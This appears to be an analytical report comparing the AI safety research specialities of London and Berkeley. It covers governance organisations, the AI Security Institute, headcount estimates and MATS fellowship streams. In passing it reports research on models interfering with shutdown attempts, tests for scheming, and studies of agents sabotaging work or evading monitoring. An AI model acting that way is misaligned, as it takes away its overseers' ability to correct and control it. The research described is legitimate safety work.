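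A subject can be a Berkeley speciality even if few researchers there study it, as long as it is rarer in London. Traditional agent foundations may be such a subject, but the typical Berkeley researcher does not prove theorems about ideal agents.

### Do Berkeley's conceptual habits survive?

One could argue that MIRI still influences how Berkeley researchers think, even though few of them now work on agent foundations. They might debate abstract arguments more often, or choose experiments based on a theory about how advanced AI could fail.

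Some evidence suggests that agent foundations and conceptual alignment are Berkeley specialities. The LessWrong team in Berkeley runs the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical alignment. This forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum in 2018, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Redwood also starts its control work from the conceptual assumption that a model may be trying to defeat its safeguards, then tests what people could do about it. Researchers can think these experiments worthwhile without having seen a model behave this way in normal use.

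London researchers also run experiments on questions that began in theory. Apollo tests for scheming, which theorists discussed long before models could do it. When Palisade reported that models interfered with attempts to shut them down, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated whether this was self-preservation or confusion about instructions. The interference disappeared when they told the model clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority. MIRI had already posed the question in theoretical work.

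Arb Research likewise matches many research agendas, including experimental ones, to a list of "orthodox alignment problems", such as the worry that corrigibility is unnatural for an agent with goals. MIRI's ideas have therefore spread through much of the field and are a poor way to distinguish Berkeley from London. AISI's alignment team published its debate work on the Alignment Forum too, and Irving and his colleagues announced Resolution there.

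## Does being near a government give London more governance research?

MIRI now puts much of its effort into policy, but many of the officials it wants to persuade are in Washington, about 2,400 miles from its Berkeley office. London's researchers are in the same city as their government. Fox and colleagues gave this as one argument for opening LISA, writing that the city's policymakers and researchers are all within 30 minutes of one another. A commenter involved in AI policy agreed that this would help, saying they had often travelled to London and visited four or five places in one day of meetings.

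London probably has more governance research than Berkeley. The British government may not be the main reason, because much of this research is for readers in other countries.

### Governance research in London

The best-known governance organisation in London is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It began at Oxford and moved its UK office to King's Cross, London, in April 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It is still in London and plans to host fellows there in summer 2027. GovAI's *Privacy Policy* gives a registered address in Old Bailey and describes the British body as a subsidiary of an American charity.

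A recent GovAI report by Luca Righetti is about bioterrorism. AI companies test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score doesn't show how much more likely an attack has become. Righetti built a simple model to estimate this from historical cases, expert judgement and forecasts. He supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%.

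Righetti equates this to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. The probability rises by 0.85 percentage points, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.0085). The estimate is hard to check against past cases because it depends on a rare but enormous disaster. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report and reached similar median estimates, but all the forecasts were very uncertain. The report is intended for the companies and governments that must decide which test results are too dangerous to accept.

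The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, writes more directly for British officials. In September 2025 it published a report on how well prepared the UK was for AI emergencies. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes its warning that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". CLTR had already urged the government to collect reports of AI incidents. According to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*, CLTR feared that ministers might not hear about failures in public services, misuse of AI systems or harm from AI companions.

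ControlAI, also in London, is mainly a campaign group. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. It also publishes policy proposals, such as *A Narrow Path* (2024), which describes how governments could prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. A strict count of researchers would probably exclude most of its staff, because they spend their time persuading politicians.

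### Governance research in the Bay Area

In 2025, MIRI published a draft international agreement on superintelligence, written by its technical governance team. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and would ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The members wouldn't trust one another, so they would track AI chips and check how people were using them. The team wrote mainly for governments and other governance researchers, and acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement didn't yet exist.

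The AI Futures Project, a small Berkeley non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes forecasts and scenarios. *AI 2027* (2025), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and escape human control. It is intended for a general audience as well as policymakers, and US Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

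UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity produces more conventional work. Its researchers wrote a guide to help companies that develop general-purpose AI models manage the models' risks, and updated it in January 2025. The guide adds detail to a voluntary framework from the American government's standards agency.

These examples don't suggest that London and Berkeley study different governance problems. ControlAI and MIRI want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, while GovAI and the Berkeley cybersecurity centre advise companies on managing risk. The clearest difference is in the intended readers. CLTR and ControlAI address the British government and Parliament, and none of the Bay Area groups has a comparable focus on Britain.

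### Secondments, hiring and requests from officials

A government can influence nearby researchers by borrowing or hiring them. GovAI has lent staff, part-time or full-time, to the UK's former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its Research Scholars, who visit GovAI for a year, have moved on to AISI and CLTR. Someone who returns from a secondment knows which questions officials are struggling with and whom to send the answers to. Berkeley researchers could do the same in Washington, but they would have to move across the country first.

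Officials can also ask for particular work. GovAI lists AISI among the organisations that have submitted projects to the non-research part of its London fellowship. But the list also includes FAR.AI, which is based in Berkeley, so an organisation doesn't have to be nearby to submit projects.

Meetings with people in government are probably easier to arrange in London. In November 2025 GovAI held an event at its office on the two years since the Bletchley summit. The speakers included the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Jade Leung, who was then the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer. Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the prime minister who is now AISI's director, was on the panel. GovAI says in its annual report that moving to London improved its ability to work with such people, though it could also have invited them to Oxford.

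This is reasonable evidence that researchers and officials in London know one another, but weaker evidence that officials determine what the researchers study, because GovAI also says it received a growing number of requests from AI companies. One of its main activities in 2025 was advising companies on their safety frameworks, which set out when a model would be too dangerous and what the company would do about it.

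When researchers do follow a government's agenda, the government may change its plans. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (December 2024), Caputo, Belfield and colleagues examined how a planned British law on the most advanced AI could deal with companies and models in other countries, a problem they thought people discussing the bill had neglected. But the bill didn't arrive, and the government's September 2026 update on AI didn't list one. Much of the analysis might apply to a later law, but the example shows the risk of choosing a topic because ministers say they will need it.

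AISI is the clearest case of government influence, because it is part of the government. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee chair that he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models (Kyle 2025). AISI later measured how far open models trailed closed ones in cyber skills, though it might have chosen this topic without the instruction. Ministers can't give such instructions to METR or GovAI.

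### Access to models by agreement

Researchers might also gain from being near a government if it can give them access to unreleased models. AISI has such access but no legal power to demand it. A parliamentary inquiry found that AISI's work had depended on voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talented staff. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), this does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that it will learn about incidents, or that a company will act if AISI judges a model to be more dangerous than the company does.

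Although AISI is part of the British state, its access to models in 2026 also depended on the American government. The Trump administration blocked non-US testing organisations from using some of the newest models. In October, Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that the new tests followed work with both the developers and the US government.

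Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised the broader problem with parliamentarians in 2026. According to the University of Oxford, he asked whether the UK had "reliable, sovereign access" to the most advanced AI. Without that access, UK officials can't be sure of being able to test these systems.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) may still help London through its relationships with companies. It has extended its research partnership with Google DeepMind, and LISA's founders described Apollo as a partner of AISI. But METR, in Berkeley, has tested Anthropic's models before release and studied the company from the inside. An organization therefore does not need to be close to a government to get this kind of access, and a good reputation with the companies might be enough.

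Depending on companies' consent could also affect what researchers are willing to publish, since it gives staff at both AISI and METR a reason to avoid embarrassing those companies. The British government has commercial interests too. When it renamed AISI, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. None of this shows that AISI has softened a finding, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

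Legal powers would change this relationship. In October 2026 the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article, says the addition would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, had also sought amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

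Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London institute that studies AI policy, criticised the plans Narayan had announced earlier that month. She noted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that they contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. In November the committee still listed the lack of a legal right to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. It recommended a new regulator to enforce the rules, with AISI providing technical evidence. If Parliament agreed, AISI might remain a research institute even under a much stricter law.

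### What changed when Safety became Security?

Kyle announced AISI's new name on 14 February 2025. According to the UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on serious risks to security. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

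Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the institute's stated remit, which has narrowed since 2023. That year the UK government said that the institute would probably study biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and trust in institutions, and might develop ways to check training data for bias.

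The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that some experts were worried the government was turning from safety to national security. Rachovitsa argues in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the institute now concentrates only on security. She points out that it removed references to "unequal outcomes" from its public material and replaced "societal impacts" with the vaguer "societal resilience".

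Rachovitsa seems right about the wording but goes too far in saying that only security remains. Of the research areas AISI lists, only cyber misuse and safeguards are security topics in the ordinary sense. Alignment, control and autonomy mostly concern what the models themselves might do, while human influence and societal resilience concern effects on people and institutions. The list doesn't show how much effort each area gets, but AISI has published substantial work outside security since it changed its name, including a large study of how AI changes people's political views that appeared in *Science* in December 2025.

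AISI's alignment research also grew after the change. It launched the Alignment Project five months after Kyle's announcement and published its alignment evaluations of Claude models later that year. Kyle had allowed for this research in his letter, where he wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this possibility.

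Bias, by contrast, seems to have been a minor part of AISI's published work even before 2025. AISI's first test results, in May 2024, covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. Hogarth's account therefore fits the early results better than it fits the original plan. The name change probably ended some research before it had properly started, and that research wouldn't appear in a comparison of publications.

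Since then, ministers have used "security" more broadly. In October 2026 Narayan proposed changing the cyber security bill to protect organisations from loss of control as well as from attackers. A London researcher who studies whether models escape supervision can therefore present the work as security research without changing what they study.

London's governance researchers share many of these priorities, but not necessarily because of AISI. GovAI describes threats to security as the central focus of its research, and Righetti's report is an example of this work. GovAI also studies jobs, inequality and privacy. It is older than AISI, and some of its former staff have gone to work there, so either organisation could have influenced the other.

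Rachovitsa sees the British government's change as part of a move towards American policy. The United States renamed its safety institute in June 2025, and both governments suggested renaming the international network of such institutes, but its members refused. If she is right, some of the pressure for security research in London came from the American government.

### A capital compared with a university town

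London has both the national government and a leading AI company's main laboratory, while in the United States the government and the leading AI companies are on opposite coasts. American researchers who want to advise Congress have good reasons to live in Washington, where Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and many other think tanks that work on AI are based. Comparing London with Berkeley leaves out all of these Washington researchers. Comparing London with Washington and the Bay Area together would probably show that London has fewer governance researchers, and might remove the impression that it specialises in the field.

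GovAI's recent history shows how strongly Washington attracts this work. It ran its first fellowship there in October 2025, a few months after moving to London. By November 2026 it had advertised for a chief of staff in Washington and was planning to appoint a head of US policy. It had also created a part-time course for people who work on American policy in government and think tanks. Its leaders evidently think it matters to be near a government, and they seem to want more than proximity to the British one.

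The move to London also gives a rough test of whether location affects research. If location had a strong effect, GovAI should have turned towards British policy after April 2025. It published a history of British AI regulation that proposed a flexible new regulator, and it continued to advise British officials. But in 2025 it also studied how the US Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs and whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in America. The four main workstreams it described for 2026 include one on US policy but none specifically on British policy.

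One year is a short time for a research programme to change, and several of these projects probably began in Oxford. GovAI's funders and audience were also international before the move. Still, the result suggests that moving to London made British officials easier to meet but did not make Britain GovAI's main subject.

Oxford is a better match for Berkeley, since both are university towns outside the capital. GovAI and its predecessor developed there under Allan Dafoe, an associate professor who studied the international politics of AI, and Trager's initiative is still there. English governance research therefore developed partly around academics, and London gained its best-known governance group when GovAI moved there from Oxford. This counts against the idea that the government's presence created London's governance community. But researchers in Oxford can attend a meeting in London and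 return the same day, which isn't practical between Berkeley and Washington.

### California's laws and Berkeley's readers

Berkeley is also fairly close to a government, since Sacramento, California's capital, is about 80 miles away. In September 2025 the state adopted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn about severe risks. Britain still had no comparable legal framework in November 2026, when the Commons committee listed missing incident reports and weak protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identified.

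Bay Area academics helped shape SB 53. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on how to regulate frontier AI models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley were two of the group's three leaders, and the state senator behind SB 53 drew on their report. People expect London's researchers to have this kind of influence, but these academics advised a state government, and their work contributed to a binding law.

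London's researchers now study the Californian rules too. GovAI expected much of its work on risk management in 2026 to help companies comply with requirements from California, New York and the European Union. It didn't mention British requirements, presumably because Britain had no comparable law. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a lead writer of the California report, spoke at GovAI's Bletchley event.

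Researchers can also reach a distant government. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, which was written on the other side of the country. That doesn't show that the scenario changed any policy. But ControlAI won the support of more than 100 parliamentarians in its home city, and a year later they hadn't secured a frontier AI law either.

Distance probably matters more for giving officials routine advice than for influencing them through a widely read scenario. An official who needs quick advice on the wording of an amendment is more likely to ask someone she has met. Being near the British government can therefore help explain why London attracts people who write detailed policy advice. It explains much less about which questions they study, because the most powerful AI companies, and the laws that already bind them, are mostly elsewhere.

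## What do counts of researchers and projects show?

London probably has more governance researchers than Berkeley, but the stereotype is about the share of each city's safety researchers who work on governance. Nobody seems to have published a count of all safety researchers in both cities by subject. The closest sources are an estimate of staff at safety organisations worldwide, the MATS fellowship's project pages, and Arb Research's review of technical agendas.

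### How the specialisation ratio works

The specialisation ratio compares an agenda's share of one city's researchers with its share of the researchers in both cities together:

*R* = (*a* / *n*) / (*A* / *N*)

Here *a* is the number of people in the city who work on the agenda, and *n* is the number of safety researchers there. *A* and *N* are the same two numbers for both cities combined. A ratio of 1 means the city does as much of this work as expected from its number of safety researchers, and a ratio of 2 means it does twice as much.

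In the earlier invented example, 60 of London's 300 researchers and 45 of Berkeley's 150 work on interpretability. Together that is 105 of 450, or 23.3%. London's share is 20%, so its ratio to the combined share is 20 / 23.3 = 0.86. Berkeley's share is 30%, which gives a ratio of 1.29.

The ratio has an upper limit that depends on how many researchers the city has. If everyone who worked on some agenda lived in Berkeley, Berkeley's ratio would be 450 / 150 = 3, whether the agenda had three researchers or 100. London has more researchers in this example, so its ratio could not exceed 1.5. A very high ratio can therefore come from one small team, so it means little without the number of people working on the agenda.

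### An estimate of 1,100 people

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worldwide, counting two half-time workers as one FTE. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 had been 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

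McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. For the non-technical organisations, he also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

He gives almost no locations, so this report's tally below combines his FTE estimates and subject labels with the cities where the organisations work. It leaves out Constellation, LISA, MATS and ARIA because offices, training programmes and funders mostly support other people's research. It also leaves out groups spread over several places, such as Timaeus, and some small ones whose city he doesn't list.

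The London column contains AISI, Google DeepMind, GovAI, Apollo, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Conjecture, ControlAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The Berkeley column contains METR, FAR.AI, Transluce, CHAI, Redwood Research, Jacob Steinhardt's university group, Palisade, ARC, MIRI and the AI Futures Project.

*Own tally of FTEs in 2025, from McAleese's estimates*

| Kind of work | London | Berkeley | London's ratio | Berkeley's ratio |
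|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 69 | 31 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2.95 |
| Theory | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.95 |
| AI control | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.95 |
| Other technical work | 40 | 40 | 0.76 | 1.47 |
| Governance and advocacy | 105 | 10 | 1.38 | 0.26 |
| All | 214 | 110 | | |

Apollo's researchers clearly belong in the London column, because Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* advertises an in-person job at an office in LISA's building. Google DeepMind is harder to classify. All 40 of its FTEs are in the London column, but MATS's *Pegah Maham* places at least one of the company's governance staff in the Bay Area.

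London has more than twice as many evaluators as Berkeley. But evaluators make up 32% of safety staff in London and 28% in Berkeley, a difference well within the error of these estimates. The gap in governance is far larger, with 49% of safety staff in London working on it and 9% in Berkeley.

The governance result is also hard to overturn. Berkeley would need 87 more governance staff to match London's share. McAleese's lists omit UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, but one university centre is unlikely to employ that many. Excluding GovAI, London's largest governance employer, would leave London's ratio at 1.41. Excluding ControlAI and MIRI because they mostly campaign would barely change the result either.

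### One employer decides who leads in evaluations

Whether London or Berkeley has more evaluators depends on how many AISI staff count as evaluators. McAleese lists 31 FTEs at METR, in Berkeley, and 19 at Apollo, in London, so Berkeley would have 12 more without AISI. London has more if at least 13 AISI staff are included. McAleese includes 50, because he labels all the AISI researchers in his technical list as evaluators. He lists another 25 AISI staff under governance.

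His figure for AISI's technical staff is now too low, since AISI reports more than 100. It doesn't publish how many of them run evaluations rather than work on, say, alignment or control. METR and Apollo don't seem to have published newer headcounts, so an update can cover only AISI's side of the comparison.

If AISI has exactly 100 technical staff and every other figure is unchanged, London has 159. Evaluators make up 31% of Berkeley's technical staff, so London would need at least 50 evaluators to have a larger share. Apollo has 19, so at least 31 would have to work at AISI.

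If governance staff are included, the threshold rises to 56, because London's many governance researchers lower the share of staff in every other field. With 40 evaluators at AISI, for example, London would have more evaluators than Berkeley. They would make up a larger share of technical staff in London than in Berkeley but a smaller share of all safety staff, so either side of the argument could cite these figures.

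The number of people working on evaluations depends partly on how evaluation is defined. AISI tests propensities as well as capabilities, and many of its alignment and control researchers run tests of some kind. A broad definition could easily include more than 56 people, while one limited to dangerous capabilities might include far fewer.

Removing AISI altogether reverses the result. On McAleese's original figures, evaluators would then make up 14% of London's safety staff and 28% of Berkeley's, and London's ratio would fall from 1.04 to 0.68. Among technical staff alone, the shares would be almost identical, at 32% and 31%. Berkeley's share depends just as heavily on one organization, because METR employs all 31 of the evaluators counted in Berkeley.

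### One label for each organisation

The zeros in the table are wrong. London has at least one large interpretability team, a group working on debate, and researchers who study AI control. These researchers are missing from those categories because McAleese gives all of an organisation's technical staff the same label. He puts Google DeepMind's 30 technical FTEs under miscellaneous research, so London's best-known interpretability team isn't counted under interpretability.

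The opposite happens with Anthropic, where he labels all 40 FTEs as interpretability. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at the company, including teams for control, alignment evaluations and model welfare, and only one has "interpretability" in its name.

A rough calculation makes the comparison somewhat more useful, but it can't establish which city leans further towards interpretability. Transluce provides all 15 of Berkeley's interpretability FTEs, out of 100 technical staff. To match this share, London would need 17 interpretability researchers among its 109 technical staff. That would be more than half of DeepMind's 30, which seems high for one of the seven safety teams that Arb Research lists there. But Transluce also builds evaluation tools, and if only eight of its 15 FTEs worked on interpretability, London would need nine.

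Few researchers work on agent foundations, wherever they live. McAleese lists 10 FTEs at MIRI, whose technical work he marks as ended in 2024, and eight at the three active groups with this label. If all eight lived in Berkeley, the city would have the highest possible ratio for agent foundations, about 2.8, but they would make up less than 7% of its safety staff.

### Who is missing from the estimate?

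A researcher at CHAI objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out others who work on AI safety. Many academics do safety research without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation. The same researcher estimated that CHAI had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, compared with McAleese's figure of 10. McAleese agreed that he was using the staff of these organisations as a proxy for the whole field.

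Correcting CHAI's figure makes little difference on its own, raising London's ratio for evaluations from 1.04 to 1.07. The academics McAleese left out are a bigger problem, and they may affect London more, because his lists include university research groups in Berkeley but none in London. Nobody knows which subjects the missing people work on, so including them could raise or lower any of the ratios.

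Other figures are probably too high. McAleese lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically relevant to governing very advanced AI. The researcher expected a similar problem with broad organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. If only four of that institute's 15 FTEs counted, governance staff would still make up 46% of London's safety staff.

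The choice of which company staff to count could change the totals far more. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, its term for adjusting a model's outputs through further training until it behaves as its developers want. Most of them are on the teams that turn a newly trained model into a product. McAleese's total for all technical safety research is 604, so including everyone who does this work could almost double it.

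Whether the people who do this training should count as safety researchers is debatable. Much of the training makes models more useful to customers, and developers would do it even if they weren't concerned about serious harm. But developers also use the same techniques to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. If 250 of these people worked in the Bay Area, for example, counting them would make every other agenda's share of researchers there much smaller, even though nobody's work had changed.

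The estimate is also more than a year old. McAleese compiled it in September 2025 and found that the number of technical FTEs was growing by about 21% a year. At that rate the field would have gained about 127 people by the following September, more than all the technical staff in the London column. The estimate omits Resolution, which started in 2026.

### What happens when the boundaries move?

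Counting the whole Bay Area instead of only Berkeley adds Anthropic, OpenAI, Goodfire, Meta, two Stanford centres and the Safe AI Forum, which studies international AI governance. MATS's *Fynn Heide, Saad Siddiqui, Isabella Duan* places the forum's mentors in the Bay Area without naming a city. On McAleese's figures, this wider definition raises the Californian total from 110 FTEs to 242.

Adding Oxford and Cambridge to London makes less difference. The tally gains 43 FTEs from David Krueger's group and two research centres in Cambridge. Oxford is almost absent, as McAleese marks the Future of Humanity Institute as closed in 2024 and doesn't list the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

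*Own tally: specialisation ratios for the English side, from McAleese's estimates*

| Areas compared | Evaluations | Governance and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| London and Berkeley | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| London and Berkeley, without AISI | 0.68 | 1.59 |
| London and the Bay Area | 1.47 | 1.62 |
| London, Oxford and Cambridge, and the Bay Area | 1.34 | 1.56 |

London leans towards governance in every version of the count. Its lean towards evaluations is very slight compared with Berkeley alone but looks strong compared with the whole Bay Area. One might expect the reverse, because the wider area includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which run extensive tests of their own models.

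This difference again comes from the labels. Extending the boundary to the Bay Area adds 132 FTEs to the Californian side, and McAleese labels none of them as evaluators. If 48 of them actually worked on evaluations, the two sides would have almost equal shares of evaluators. That would be over a third of the added staff, so London may well lean more towards evaluations than the Bay Area does, though by less than the table suggests.

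The Bay Area as a whole very probably devotes a larger share of its technical research to interpretability than London does, though Berkeley alone may not. McAleese labels 84 of the Bay Area's 209 technical FTEs as interpretability. Even if only 10 of Anthropic's 40 belonged in that category, the share would still be 26%. London would match that only if 29 of DeepMind's 30 technical staff worked on interpretability.

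### Where MATS projects take place

Data from the MATS fellowship describe projects rather than staff. The fellowship places fellows in streams, each with its own mentors and agenda. According to MATS, the summer 2026 round was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Some stream pages list both a location and a subject, so a reader can compare the cities without classifying each organisation as a whole.

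*Own tally of 15 MATS streams, by subject and location of the mentors or project*

| Subject | London | Bay Area | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | AISI | METR | |
| Interpretability | Google DeepMind; Anthropic | Transluce | |
| Conceptual alignment | Google DeepMind | ARC | Abram Demski (Grand Rapids) |
| Empirical alignment | Apollo | | |
| Governance | | Google DeepMind; Safe AI Forum; a mentor at Constellation | Harvard (Boston); a mentor in Washington |
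| Several subjects | | | Princeton (New York) |

The table has five streams in London, six in the Bay Area and four elsewhere. These are too few to calculate shares, and they aren't a random sample. Several pages don't list a cohort, so some streams may belong to the round that MATS will begin in January 2027. The table also omits AI control, which isn't part of the stereotype.

Individual streams can still be counterexamples. MATS's *Victoria Krakovna* describes conceptual research on deceptive alignment and the design of realistic tests for scheming. Krakovna works at Google DeepMind, and her fellows must work together in person in London. In the Bay Area, MATS's *Megan Kinniment* describes projects at METR, including tests of whether agents sabotage products or evade monitoring. The only stream in the table with a purely agent foundations agenda is in Michigan.

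None of the London streams is about governance, which is surprising given the size of that field in the city. One reason may be that young governance researchers in London can join another programme. According to AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026*, GovAI ran a fellowship there from June to August, at the same time as the MATS summer round.

Missing locations are another possible reason. MATS's *Policy and Governance* describes eight streams for autumn 2026 but gives the mentor's work location for only two. MATS has also named GovAI as a source of mentors, so MATS may have governance streams in London that don't appear in the table.

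### Why streams are a biased sample

MATS has always had more fellows in Berkeley than in London. According to MATS, fellows typically choose London to be near their mentor or because they prefer to work in the UK. The London streams therefore depend on the few British employers whose staff agree to mentor. AISI, Apollo and Google DeepMind lead four of the five London streams in the table and also dominate the technical half of McAleese's London column, so the two sources partly count the same employers.

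Visas also affect where people work. MATS can arrange American visas for fellows in Berkeley but doesn't offer visa support for London. It says it can probably find a place in London for people who have trouble getting an American visa. A fellow's location may therefore depend on their citizenship as well as their research interests.

Streams also differ greatly in size. Neel Nanda had worked with about 60 MATS fellows when MATS published *Neel Nanda*. MATS counted 446 fellows in its first four years, so this London mentor may have worked with roughly one in seven of them. In the stream Anthropic leads, dozens of researchers from several organisations have pitched projects in a single round. A tally of streams gives each of these two streams the same weight as one with a single fellow.

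It isn't always obvious which city a project belongs to. MATS reported in its retrospective that 52% of fellows' presentations featured interpretability in the winter of 2023–24, when the main programme was in Berkeley. If a mentor in London supervised some of those projects remotely, a count by fellow would assign them to Berkeley and a count by mentor would assign them to London. Either way, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that young researchers went to Berkeley mainly for theory.

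### Agendas that the stereotype leaves out

Arb Research's 2025 review can't settle the main comparison because it deliberately excludes policy, misuse and tests of general capabilities. It therefore leaves out nearly all governance research, METR's time horizons and much of AISI's work on cyber attacks. It also relies on public papers and posts, so it misses research that companies and governments keep private. But it covers many technical agendas that don't appear in the usual descriptions of either city's research.

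Redwood Research introduced the field of AI control and still specialises in it. In the tally from McAleese's figures, control therefore looks like a purely Berkeley subject, with 10 FTEs there and none in London. However, Arb Research lists AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Redwood as working on control. Google DeepMind has a team for loss of control, and Anthropic has one for control.

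Of the four MATS streams that are mainly about control and have a stated location, three are in London (two at AISI and one at Apollo) and one, led by Redwood, is in the Bay Area. Four streams are far too few to show that London specialises in control, but they do show that the zero in the first table is misleading. Control research seems to have started in Berkeley and become established in both cities.

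Other agendas aren't clearly associated with either city. In unlearning, researchers try to remove a particular skill or piece of knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, without retraining it from scratch. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 FTEs work on this. Even the lower figure is more than McAleese's eight for active agent foundations groups. The people Arb Research names work in many different places, and nobody seems to describe unlearning as typical of London or Berkeley.

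Forecasting is harder to count. Arb Research leaves strategy out of its review, and McAleese labels the AI Futures Project as advocacy, although it mainly writes forecasts. He counts 25 FTEs at Epoch AI under forecasting but doesn't say which city they work in. In autumn 2026, MATS offered fellows a forecasting stream that builds on *AI 2027*. London has no obvious equivalent of the AI Futures Project, though GovAI consulted forecasters for its report on bioterrorism. Forecasting may therefore be more typical of Berkeley than of London, but this difference could disappear if the AI Futures Project, which has only five FTEs, moved.

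## How much do people and organisations move between the two cities?

Many researchers move between cities, especially early in their careers, and a count by city doesn't show this. In April 2024, 36 fellows from the MATS research programme began a four-month extension of projects they had started during its ten-week main programme in Berkeley. MATS reports that 45% of them (about 16 people) worked at LISA in London, 11% (about four) worked at FAR Labs in Berkeley, and the rest worked remotely.

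### From Berkeley to London with MATS

Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith co-founded both MATS and LISA, according to MATS. For several years they ran the MATS fellowship so that fellows could start in Berkeley and continue in London. For summer 2025, MATS advertised a main programme in Berkeley and an extension of 6 to 12 months "in London by default" (MATS, 2025).

Visa rules explain much of this arrangement. Citizens of many countries can visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa, which is enough for a ten-week programme but not for a four-month extension. A B-1 visitor visa allows up to 180 days but can take much longer to get. MATS found that fellows could get permission to do independent research in London for up to six months. London also suited fellows whose mentors worked in British or nearby time zones.

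Almost all the fellows wanted the extension because they had only just built up momentum in their research. They therefore continued their Berkeley projects in London, usually meeting their mentors less often. This suggests that moving to London doesn't in itself change what people study, although four months is a short time and the fellows had committed to their projects before they arrived. It also means some papers written at LISA report research that began in Berkeley.

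The fellows had plenty of contact with London's researchers. Apollo and other organisations gave regular talks at LISA, and MATS arranged a visit to Google DeepMind, where fellows could pitch their projects to its safety researchers. Of the fellows who signed up to work at LISA, 58% came regularly, 25% came less often and 17% hardly came at all.

Some London organisations also have roots in MATS, a Berkeley fellowship. MATS lists Apollo, one of London's main evaluators, and Leap Labs among the organisations its alumni co-founded. Both were early tenants of LISA.

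MATS's route from Berkeley to London is now less fixed. The main programme that begins in January 2027 will run in both cities, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists Berkeley, London and Washington as locations for the extension. MATS had the equivalent of two full-time research managers in London in 2024, and its staff page now lists at least seven there. Berkeley is still the larger site. According to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, an AI-written listing, most fellows would be in Berkeley for the main programme because only a few mentors were in the UK.

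### What happened to AISI's San Francisco office?

AISI had just over 30 staff in London when it announced in May 2024 that it would open an office in San Francisco that summer. AISI said in *Announcing our San Francisco office* that the office would help it hire, work closely with the American safety institute and meet more researchers. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that AISI also wanted to get closer to Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned to start by hiring a research director and a technical team.

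Labour won the general election in July and began looking for savings. News International's *UK reshapes its AI strategy under pressure to cut costs* reported later that summer that the government was considering scrapping the office, which was already late. It relied on one source close to the technology department, who thought cutting back on AI safety was an easy way for Labour to look different from the Conservatives.

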